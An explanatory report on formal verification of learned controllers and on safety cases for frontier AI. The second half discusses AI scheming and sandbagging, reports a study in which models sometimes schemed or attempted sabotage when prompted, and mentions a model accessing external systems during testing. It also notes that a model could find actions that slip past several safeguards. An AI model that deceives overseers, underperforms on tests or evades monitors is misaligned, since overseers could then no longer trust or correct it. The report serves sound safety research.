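# What formal verification of learned controllers has proved, and what safety cases for advanced AI need

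## What does it mean to prove something about a learned controller?

A learned controller is a trained function, usually a neural network, that maps observations to actions. Researchers have trained small ones to balance pendulums, hold quadrotors at a set height and keep a car at a safe distance from the car ahead. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely written requirement. Computer scientists developed it for ordinary hardware and software, whose logic an engineer can read. A neural network's logic is instead encoded in hundreds or thousands of numbers set by training, not written by a person. Since about 2017, researchers have proved properties of learned controllers, and the field now has its own tools, benchmarks and yearly competitions.

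Much of the interest in these proofs comes from safety engineering. A safety case is a document in which a developer argues, step by step and from evidence, that people can safely use a system for a particular purpose and in a particular setting. A proof can be part of that evidence, but how strongly it supports the argument depends on exactly what it proves.

### A controller, a car and a requirement

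Adaptive cruise control is a convenient example because the task is familiar and researchers have verified several versions of it. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which describes a friendly competition between verification tools, gives one version in full. The controller is a neural network with five layers of 20 neurons each. It takes five numbers as input: the driver's set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed. It outputs one number, an acceleration command.

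Engineers call the thing being controlled the plant. On the road the plant is a pair of cars. In a proof it is a set of equations, and here they are short. Position changes at the rate of the velocity v, velocity changes at the rate of the acceleration a, and the acceleration follows the command u according to

a′ = −2a + 2u − 0.0001v²

where the last term stands for air drag. The car therefore needs something like half a second to get most of the way to a newly commanded acceleration. Controller and plant form a loop. Every 0.1 seconds the network reads the current state and issues a command, the equations carry the cars forward under that command, and the network reads the new state.

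Verification can cover the network alone (open loop) or the network and plant as they interact over time (closed loop). Open-loop requirements usually concern the network's outputs, while closed-loop requirements concern the states of the plant (Tran and Xiang, 2020, *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*). For example, "the command is negative whenever the gap is under 20 metres" is an open-loop requirement, while "the gap never falls under 20 metres" is a closed-loop one, which can't be proved or disproved without equations for the cars.

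The specification is the precise statement to be proved, including the inputs or starting states it covers. In the competition's version, the lead car starts 79 to 100 metres ahead, travelling at 32 to 32.2 metres per second, and the controlled car travels at 30 to 30.2. These starting states are called the initial set. The lead car then slows down, with a command of −2. For the next 5 seconds, called the horizon, the distance between the cars must be at least 10 metres plus the distance the controlled car would travel in 1.4 seconds at its current speed. That comes to about 52 metres at the start, so the requirement is much stricter than not crashing. All four tools in the 2026 competition verified the specification, the slowest in 3.2 seconds.

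### Testing, falsification and proof

The initial set in that example contains infinitely many starting states, so an engineer could simulate a million of them, see no violation, and still not know for certain that the rest are safe. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about networks in general. The input space is effectively infinite, and a network that does well on a large sample may still fail on new inputs or on inputs chosen by an attacker.

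Falsification is a more purposeful kind of testing. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues) defines it as finding disturbances in the environment that cause the system to fail. One failure is enough to show that the system violates its specification. The search can treat the controller as a black box, so it works on systems far too complicated for proof. But, as *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) stresses, a search that finds no failure gives no guarantee, because it may not have tried the failing case.

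A proof has to cover every case, so verification tools compute with whole sets instead of single points. For a network f, the statement to prove is that for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) lies in a set Y. A common approach passes all of X through the network layer by layer to get a set that contains every output the network could produce from X. If that set lies inside Y, the statement is true for every input in X, even if there are infinitely many. For a closed loop, the tool alternates between the network and the plant, carrying a set of possible states from one control step to the next until the time horizon.

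### A proof by hand

A network small enough for pencil and paper shows how this goes. Many of the networks in this literature alternate weighted sums with a simple function called ReLU, which replaces a negative number with zero and leaves other numbers alone. Take one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons, and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The claim is that y is never more than 1.5. Here y is just the absolute value of x, so its true maximum is 1. There is no such shortcut with thousands of neurons, so we will proceed as if we didn't know this.

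The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in the calculation with a lower and an upper bound. Since x lies in [−1, 1], so does −x, and therefore ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both lie in [0, 1]. Adding the bounds puts y in [0, 2]. The upper bound is above 1.5, so the calculation doesn't prove the claim. It doesn't refute the claim either, because it doesn't produce an input that violates it.

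The trouble is that y = 2 would require x = 1 and x = −1 at the same time. Interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as if they had separate inputs. The remedy is to cut the input range at 0 and repeat the calculation on each half:

| Range of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Bounds on y | Is y ≤ 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 2] | unknown |
| [−1, 0] | 0 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | verified |
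| [0, 1] | [0, 1] | 0 | [0, 1] | verified |

The two halves together cover every x, so the claim holds. The cut did not have to be exactly at 0. A cut at 0.2 gives upper bounds of 1.2 and 1, which are low enough to prove the claim. But no number of cuts could prove that y never exceeds 0.9, because x = 1 gives y = 1.

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) works through a slightly larger case, a toy network that computes a steering angle from an intruder's distance (4 to 6) and approach angle (1 to 5). The steering angle must not exceed 20. Plain interval arithmetic gives bounds of [0, 22], which is inconclusive. Splitting the range of approach angles in half and checking each half separately tightens the bounds to [2, 20], just enough for a proof.

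### Three verdicts, and the price of precision

Verification tools return one of three verdicts: verified (the tool has proved the property), falsified (it has found a counterexample), or unknown (it has done neither). In the hand calculation, [0, 2] was an over-approximation, a set that contains every possible output and perhaps some impossible ones. If the whole set satisfies the requirement, every possible output does too, but if part of the set violates it, the violating outputs may all be impossible, so the property could still hold.

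A verification method is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete, as Liu and colleagues define the term, if it never returns unknown and reports a violation only where there is one. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete, so tools built on over-approximation also search for real failures. The tool in *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) runs simulations from 1,000 random starting points whenever its over-approximation touches the unsafe region. It returns unsafe if any simulation fails and unknown otherwise.

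An unknown verdict reflects the tool's precision and gives very little information about the controller. In one benchmark from the 2026 competition, tools try to verify that a network keeps a double pendulum within certain limits for one second. CORA returned unknown after 5.6 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 225 pieces and verified the property in 67 seconds, and JuliaReach verified it with 72 pieces in nearly 14 minutes.

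Wang and colleagues prove that, for a single network, repeated splitting can bring the bounds as close to the true range as one likes in a finite number of steps. But the number of boxes grows quickly with the number of inputs. Halving every input once turns one box into 2 boxes if there is one input, 32 if there are five and about a billion if there are thirty. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, a 2018 paper that builds on this approach, warns that splitting becomes drastically less efficient as the number of inputs grows.

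The alternative is to keep better track of how quantities depend on one another. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) describes a family of methods that bound each neuron with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. In the two-neuron network, for x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, the exact maximum, without any splitting. The bound is rarely exact on a real network, because the gap between line and function builds up from layer to layer, and tracking the dependencies takes extra time.

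Tran and colleagues measured the trade-off between speed and conclusive results on 45 networks for an aircraft collision avoidance system, checking one safety property on each. Their fastest method took 3 seconds in total and settled whether the property held for 2 of the 45. A tighter over-approximation took 52 seconds and settled 29. An exact method took 1,371 seconds and settled all 45, proving the property for 42 networks and finding violations in the other 3.

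### The fine print in every result

Every result in this field has the form "this property holds for this network, plant model, initial set and horizon". For an open-loop result, a set of inputs replaces the last three conditions. Manganaris and colleagues organise their survey of robot controllers around almost the same template. Small changes to the conditions can reverse a verdict.

Cruise control again gives the clearest case of a correct proof failing to carry over to a plant model that most people would regard as nearly identical. Tran and colleagues tested a network of the same size as the one in the competition, with a harder braking command for the lead car (−5) and a shorter starting gap of 59 to 62 metres. They first used a linear plant model without friction. Over 5 seconds, the tool verified the safe distance when the lead car started at 27 to 30 metres per second, and found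 violations when it started at 24 to 27. They then added a friction term, 0.0001v², which is 0.09 at 30 metres per second, compared with 10 from the lead car's braking command. The controller was now unsafe at every starting speed they tried. They had trained the network on the linear model, and called the result surprising. Friction may not account for the whole change, because the linear model also moves in steps of 0.1 seconds while the other is continuous.

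The verdict also depends on how one models the loop. In a single-pendulum benchmark described by Sasaki and colleagues, three tools verified that the pendulum's angle stays within a given range from 0.5 to 1 second after the start. They modelled a network that updates its command every 0.05 seconds and holds it constant between updates. The fourth tool, immrax, supports only a network that responds continuously. In that model the same controller fails, because from one corner of the initial set the pendulum reaches the range too late. The verdicts don't contradict each other, because they concern two different loops.

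Researchers have proved a few kinds of properties. Output bounds, like y ≤ 1.5 above, limit a network's output for a given set of inputs. A robustness radius is the size of input change within which a network's decision provably stays the same; Kwiatkowska and Zhang call the largest such radius the maximal safe radius. Both concern the network alone. Reachability results bound all the states that the closed loop can enter within a time horizon, as in the 5-second cruise control proofs. Stability results show that the system settles towards a target and stays near it. These proofs usually use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every path the system can take.

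An invariant is a set of states that the system never leaves once inside, so a safety proof that uses one isn't limited to a fixed time horizon. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) gives the invariant p > 0 and 2Bp ≥ v² for cruise control, where p is the gap to the car ahead, v is the relative speed and B is the strongest available braking. A car braking at B sheds a closing speed of v over a distance of v²/(2B), so the condition means that there is still room to stop. A controller that always preserves it never hits the car ahead, however long the drive.

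*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) also reports cruise control proofs that cover unlimited time. Those proofs assume the lead car holds a constant speed, and they rule out only collisions. In the competition's 5-second version, the lead car brakes and the controller must keep a gap of around 50 metres.

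## What must a safety case for advanced AI show?

Someone writing a safety case starts from a decision, such as whether to release a system, and works back to the statements that would justify it, whereas a verification engineer starts from a precise statement and works out whether it is true. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and many other industries have since adopted them. Their use for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, dates mostly from 2024.

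### Claims, arguments and evidence

Many safety cases are made up of claims, evidence and arguments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object. Evidence, such as a test result or a proof, establishes a fact. An argument is the reasoning that leads from evidence or smaller claims to the claim.

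Take the claim that a car with adaptive cruise control will not hit the car ahead on a motorway. No single piece of evidence could support all of that, so an engineer splits it into subclaims:

- the controller keeps a safe gap in the equations that stand for the two cars;
- the equations describe the real cars closely enough;
- the sensors measure distance and speed accurately enough;
- drivers use the system only on roads where all this holds.

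A reachability proof could support the first subclaim. The second needs measurements on a test track, and the fourth depends on what drivers do. The argument is the reason for thinking that the four subclaims together imply the top claim. This argument has a gap because none of the subclaims covers brake failure. Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater, and it can invalidate a case even when all the evidence is sound.

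The argument is also the part that writers most easily leave out. Feakins and colleagues point to a published template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no explanation of why that evidence is enough.

Formal proof fits best where the reasoning is deductive. Lee and colleagues give the example of a system that cannot send sensitive data out because it has no external network access. They add that deduction needs stable premises and is rarely sufficient for behaviour that is probabilistic or emerges from training. For those parts of a case, developers must generalise from tests, estimate probabilities, explain past failures or compare the system with a similar one.

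### Inability, control and trust

In 2024 Clymer and colleagues categorized the arguments a developer might make that an advanced model is safe, and researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute later built on their framework. Three of the arguments matter most here: that the model is not capable of causing a given harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, and that the model can be trusted not to cause it.

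The simplest argument is an inability argument. In its strongest form, as Lee and colleagues put it, the system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". If that is true, the developer needs no safeguards and does not have to know the model's goals. But developers are working to make models more capable, so the argument tends to stop being true. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* described OpenAI as tightening its controls while its models reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

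In a control argument, developers accept that the model could do serious harm and rely on restrictions around it, such as limits on access, monitoring and human review. Lee and colleagues' version has two further premises: nobody will modify the system so that it can use its dangerous capabilities, and nobody will steal the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Developers usually want several safeguards in case one fails. If two safeguards each miss one dangerous action in 100, and their misses are independent, together they miss one in 10,000. But a model that can predict how both work might search for an action that gets past both, in which case the misses are not independent and the one-in-10,000 figure no longer holds.

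The third kind of argument is about what the model is disposed to do. Much of the concern is about scheming, which Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) describes as AI systems hiding their true capabilities and objectives and covertly pursuing misaligned goals. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and Ho (2026) gave Gemini models opportunities to scheme during coding tasks in Google's own alignment research codebases. In a real internal deployment setting, the models did not scheme unprompted, but they sometimes schemed or attempted sabotage when prompts encouraged agency or gave them a hidden goal. These results are useful evidence for trusting the models only under some prompts, so a safety case based on them would also have to show which prompts the model will receive in use.

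### Safety cases for training runs

Most early work on frontier safety cases dealt with whether to deploy a finished model, but a model can do damage before it is deployed. In August 2026 OpenAI said that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, and the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company now thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

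*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes the guidelines in more detail. A case has to cover alignment training, containment and live monitoring. Someone outside the group that wrote the case then writes a dissenting report, looking for flaws and estimating the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, training pauses automatically. OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing all affected runs at once if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case. The company was still implementing these measures when it published them.

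Most of these steps concern who checks a case and who can stop a run. Both are sensible to settle, and a veto held by several people is useful even when the argument under review is weak. But a company could follow every step and still approve a case whose top claim is too vague to test.

### DeepMind's inability case and its reviewers

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case specific enough to examine in detail. Its top claim is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six outsiders, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months and had little contact with DeepMind.

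The core of the case is short. Let H stand for severe harm from scheming, S for stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and A for basic situational awareness, roughly the ability to reason about what one is and where one is running. Then:

1. H requires both S and A.
2. The model lacks S, or it lacks A.
3. Therefore the model cannot cause H.

The conclusion follows logically, and a computer could check that step instantly. All the difficulty is in showing that the first two lines, which are statements about the world, are true.

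For the first line, DeepMind relied partly on a comparison with human employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. Barrett and colleagues responded by citing two accidents, neither of which required stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. CrowdStrike is the stronger example because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the $1 billion that the reviewers use as a threshold for severe harm. Both were mistakes, so they aren't evidence of how often a deliberately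 harmful change would get through. But they are a real problem for the first line because they show that one accepted change can be enough to cause great damage.

The evidence for the second line comes from five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The reviewers judged that the results moderately support the narrow claim that the model does poorly on these tasks. They found only weak support for the claim the safety case needs, which is that the model lacks these abilities in deployment. The model might have better tools or more accumulated context in deployment than in the tests. It might also have deliberately underperformed on the tests, known as sandbagging, which DeepMind had not ruled out.

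The reviewers also found undefined and ambiguous terms before they reached the evidence. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They could not tell whether "the model" meant the network alone or the network with its tools, memory and guardrails. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees.

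The reviewers held DeepMind's case to the standard of a deployment decision, although it was unclear whether the company had used it to make one or had written it as research. They also praised the case as unusually explicit and said its gaps reflect the state of the field. I think that last point matters, because a vaguer case would have given them much less to criticise.

### How much of the evidence is formal proof?

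Barrett and colleagues draw on experience in other safety-critical industries to argue that behavioural tests of a black-box model cannot by themselves justify a high-stakes deployment. Formal proof is an obvious candidate for the additional evidence needed, but it has played a small part in the literature so far.

Lee and colleagues, mostly at the Australian research agency CSIRO, reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and structured safety arguments published up to August 2025. They classify 14 of the studies, or one in eight, as using formal methods for evidence, and another four by inference. About three times as many use testing or other empirical evidence. Most of the studies are about how to build safety cases, and a few don't concern AI, so the formal methods figure is a poor guide to what developers do in practice. It also doesn't separate proofs about a neural network from proofs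 about the ordinary software around it.

The same review found that studies often leave the standard of acceptable safety unclear. Many argue that a system is no worse than some baseline without showing that the baseline was safe. At most a tenth of the studies connect their claims to monitoring and governance after deployment.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think formal methods will probably struggle with neural networks that have general-purpose capabilities, because engineers have long questioned how practical these methods are even for modest software. They say this in passing and don't argue for it in detail. Their doubt is reasonable for proofs that cover a whole model, but it applies less to proofs about a small component or an access rule.

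Their main criticism is that frontier AI researchers have borrowed the name and prestige of safety cases while mostly arguing at the end that a finished model has shown no dangerous behaviour. In established industries, a safety case grows with the system, from the first design decisions to the day it goes out of service. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of careful choices throughout its development, and the tests before release are only one part of the argument. A case made at the end risks becoming what British safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision somebody has already made.

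Part of this criticism now looks dated. OpenAI's September guidelines apply during training, and in November its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment in turn, though neither document is a safety case in the full sense. Some of the criticized researchers had also been open about how much was unsettled. In *Safety Cases*, for example, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues present the method as useful for showing decision-makers that a system is safe, and list open questions about how to do it.

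### Six demands on a claim

The same omissions recur across these documents and make their claims hard to assess. These omissions suggest six things that a claim must specify before anyone can judge whether the evidence supports it. The list is this report's summary, and none of the documents sets it out in this form.

| Demand | What the claim must fix | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| System | Whether it covers the model alone or also its tools, memory and safeguards | Barrett and colleagues want reviewers to have "a model of the assured system" |
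| Harm | Which events count, and how large they must be | Barrett and colleagues consider review impossible "unless the system property being assured is fully defined" |
| Conditions | Who uses the system, where and for what | *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* has the phrase "safe enough in a given operational context" |
| Opposition | Who or what may be working against the tests and safeguards | Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind gives "no proof of absence of sandbagging" |
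| Duration | How long the claim holds, and what would end it | Barrett and colleagues want "justification for the duration of safety case validity" |
| Confidence | How sure the developer is, and whether that is sure enough | Barrett and colleagues want "an assessment of confidence in the top-level claim" |

Much of the wording comes from a single review, but the other documents are consistent with it. For example, OpenAI's plan to pause training when a new flaw undermines a case is a rule about duration. Opposition is the item most open to dispute, because the reviewers treat sandbagging as a weakness in the evidence and don't give it its own heading. It belongs in a separate item because it affects how much the rest of the evidence is worth. A thousand passed tests are weaker evidence of safety if the system can recognise a test and has a reason to pass than if it is indifferent to testing.

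The cruise control proof from the 2026 competition meets some of these demands very well. It specifies the system (a particular network and a set of equations), the harm (too small a gap), the conditions (a range of starting states) and the duration (5 seconds). The only opposition it considers is a lead car that brakes in a prescribed way. The result is almost certain to hold for the equations, but the proof does not show how well they match a real car.

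### Splitting one claim into leaves

Suppose that a software company wants to use an AI coding agent on the service that sends updates to its customers' computers. The agent writes changes, and two human reviewers must approve each one before release. The catastrophe is an update that crashes more than a million customers' machines, an event like the CrowdStrike failure but smaller. A top claim that meets the six demands might read:

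*For the next 90 days, the agent, with its current tools and permissions and used only by the company's own engineers to propose changes, will not cause such a crash, whether by mistake or on purpose. The chance that this is wrong is below 1 in 1,000.*

There are at least three routes to the crash. The agent could release a harmful update itself. Reviewers could approve a harmful change that it wrote. Or its earlier work could have weakened the review process, so that something harmful gets through later. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the chances of these, and p₄ is the chance of a crash by some route that nobody has thought of, then

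P(crash) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄

whether or not the routes are independent. Showing that each term is at most 1 in 4,000 would be enough. This step is mathematics, and quite easy mathematics. The leaves, where the splitting stops and evidence has to take over, are more mixed.

| Leaf | Is it a mathematical statement? | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The release program accepts an update only with valid signatures from two reviewers | Yes | A proof about the program's code |
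| 2. No chain of permissions leads from the agent's account to the signing keys | Yes | An exhaustive check of the permission rules |
| 3. Nobody can forge a signature with a feasible amount of computation | Yes, once "feasible" has a definition | A proof that assumes certain problems are hard |
| 4. The running machines match the code and rules in leaves 1 and 2 | No | Inspection and security testing |
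| 5. Reviewers reject the harmful changes that the agent writes | No | Trials with planted changes |
| 6. The agent cannot write a harmful change that reviewers would miss | No | Tests of capability |
| 7. The agent will not try to, and will not do it by accident | No | Tests of behaviour, study of past errors |
| 8. The agent's earlier work has not weakened the review process | No | Audits |
| 9. There is no other likely route to the crash | No | Hazard analysis and outside review |

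A leaf counts as mathematical here if every term in it refers to something exactly defined, such as a program, a set of rules or a number. Leaf 5 is not mathematical because "reviewers" are people and "harmful" has no exact definition. Leaves 5, 6 and 7 are the control, inability and trust arguments again. Any one of them would close the second route if the company could establish it firmly enough.

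For leaf 5, if reviewers catch all n planted changes, the company can be 95% confident that their miss rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 4,000 therefore takes about 12,000 planted changes without a miss, and that is enough only if the agent submits no more than one harmful change in the 90 days. It also assumes that the planted changes resemble the ones the agent would write. An agent trying to cause a crash would choose the kind of change reviewers tend to miss, so the average miss rate would understate the risk.

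The three mathematical leaves are all about conventional software, not the neural network. A leaf about the network could be that, for every input of up to 1,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads), the network never outputs the command that releases an update. This is an open-loop statement, with a set X of inputs and a set Y of permitted outputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, X would contain more than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs. A proof would also help only with the first route, and leaves 1 and 2 already block that route more easily.

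For the second route, Y would have to be the set of changes that don't crash customers' machines, and defining it would require an exact description of those machines and everything running on them. The company could get a partial guarantee by requiring, with each change, a proof that the updated program never crashes on any input its specification allows. Part of leaf 5 would then be proved mathematically, but the proofs would verify only the code the agent wrote, not the agent itself.

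## What has been proved about a controller's network on its own?

The best-known open-loop proofs, which cover the network without the plant, are about a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from hitting other aircraft.

### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

ACAS Xu advises an unmanned aircraft when to turn. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a concern because certified aircraft hardware has little memory. As an experiment, they trained 45 neural networks to replace it, which took up less than 3 megabytes in total. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but it could still give bad advice in situations between those tested.

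*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) set out to close that gap. Each network takes five numbers: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle θ at which it appears, its relative heading ψ, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude (nine values) determine which of the 45 networks is used. That network scores five options (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the one with the lowest score becomes the new advice. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers.

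The team checked ten properties. The first says that if the intruder is far away and much slower, "clear of conflict" must score no more than 1,500. With distances in feet and speeds in feet per second, this is

ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1145, v_int ≤ 60 ⟹ y_clear ≤ 1500

The third says that if the intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching, the network must not choose "clear of conflict":

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960 ⟹ y_clear > the lowest of the other four scores

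The angles are in radians, so a ψ of 3.10 or more means that the aircraft are flying in almost exactly opposite directions. Property 3 is a modest check of collision avoidance, because good advice would have had to come much earlier. At a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second, the aircraft cover 1,800 feet in less than a second, and even a strong turn changes the heading by only 3 degrees per second.

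| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: "clear" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" is not the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear" | 42 | all proved | 8 hours |
| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: not "clear" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 hours |
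| 5. Intruder near, coming from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation, last advice "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | refuted | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder nearby, last advice "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 hours |
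| 10. Distant intruder, in a narrower range: "clear" | 1 | proved | 5.5 hours |

Reluplex checked 171 combinations of network and property. It proved that the property held in 130, showed that it failed in 36, and ran out of time on 5. The checks that finished took about ten days of computing in total.

Property 2, one of the two refuted properties, failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the team later decided that this was acceptable. The networks strongly prefer to repeat their previous advice, so one that has just advised a turn may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to the other, property 8, exposed a real fault, an input where the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

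None of the ten properties establishes that the aircraft will not collide. That is a closed-loop claim, and researchers who later studied the networks in a closed loop found unsafe behaviour.

### Splitting a network into linear cases

A ReLU neuron is active when it passes its input on unchanged and inactive when it outputs zero. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network is a linear formula, and standard methods can find its maximum quickly.

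The network from the hand proof is y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1. If only the first neuron is active, then y = x, which is at most 1. If only the second is active, then y = −x, which is also at most 1. If both are active or both inactive, x must be 0, so y is 0. These are the only four cases, so y never exceeds 1.

The number of cases doubles with each neuron, so 300 neurons give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so there is probably no shortcut that always works, and every known method takes exponential time on the hardest networks. Before their work, specialised tools could handle only networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons.

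Reluplex puts off splitting for as long as possible. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, and lets neurons break the ReLU rule temporarily while it repairs one violation at a time. The paper illustrates this with the same two-neuron network, asking whether any x from 0 to 1 gives a y from 0.5 to 1:

1. Every quantity starts at 0, so y is too low. The algorithm raises y to 0.5, and raises the first neuron's output to 0.5 so that the sum is right.
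2. The first neuron now outputs 0.5 from an input of 0, which is impossible. The algorithm raises its input to 0.5, and x has to follow.
3. With x at 0.5, the second neuron's input must be −0.5. Its output is already 0, as it should be.

All the constraints now hold, so x = 0.5 is a solution. The algorithm found it without splitting on any neuron, which would have meant checking the active and inactive cases separately. In the ACAS Xu experiments, it split on a neuron only after five failed repairs, and splitting on about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle the state of all the others. Property 1 still needed 1.5 million splits across the 41 networks.

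### Linear bounds, and branch and bound

Today's fastest tools work the other way round. They start with a cheap bound that covers all the cases at once, and split only where the bound is too loose. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Then two straight lines enclose its output:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. To find an upper bound on the network's output, the tool works backwards from the output layer. It replaces each neuron with the upper line if the neuron pushes the result up, and with the lower line if it pushes the result down. What remains is a linear formula in the inputs, and its maximum over a box of inputs is easy to calculate. This is linear bound propagation.

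Take two inputs between −1 and 1, the output

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

and the claim that y is at most 2.5. Both neurons have inputs between −2 and 2, so the upper line for each is (z + 2)/2. Adding the two lines gives y ≤ x₁ + 2, which can be as high as 3, so the claim is undecided. The tool now splits on one neuron (branch), recalculates (bound), and splits again only where it has to:

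| Case | Bound on y | Is y ≤ 2.5? |
|---|---|---|
| No split | x₁ + 2, at most 3 | unknown |
| First neuron inactive | (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2, at most 2 | verified |
| First neuron active | (3x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2, at most 3 | unknown |
| Both neurons active | 2x₁, at most 2 | verified |
| First active, second inactive | x₁ + x₂, at most 2 | verified |

The proof needs only three cases instead of four, but in a large network one good bound can eliminate an enormous number of cases. A tool can also split the range of an input, as in the hand proof. Splitting inputs tends to suit networks that have only a few of them.

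The choice of α also affects how tight the bound is. If the second neuron in the example had a minus sign, an α of 1 would give an upper bound of 3, while an α of 0 would give 2, the exact maximum. α,β-CROWN, the strongest tool at present, searches for good slopes automatically and uses the conditions from each split to tighten the bounds further.

VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for open-loop verification tools, shows how much splitting adds. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic 2026 entrant, looks for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without splitting. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that it proved 54 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties. α,β-CROWN, which uses similar bounds but also splits, proved all 139.

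### What a robustness radius covers

A controller with discrete actions, such as ACAS Xu, has a robustness radius r at an input x if it chooses the same action for every input within r of x. "Within r" usually means that each input number differs from its value in x by at most r.

A controller with continuous actions needs a different definition, because almost any change in its input changes its output slightly. One has to choose a tolerance ε, and the radius is then the largest r for which

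|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every x′ within r of x

For cruise control, the tolerance ε might be an acceleration of 0.1 metres per second squared. If the command never changes by more than 2 units per unit of change in the input, the radius is at least 0.1/2 = 0.05. The radius means little unless ε is given with it, because a large enough ε makes any controller look robust.

Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary input points. At three of them, the advice stayed the same for input changes of up to 0.1, the largest they tried. At the other two, it stayed the same for changes of up to 0.025 but not 0.05. Proofs for larger changes took much longer. At one of the points, the proof took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

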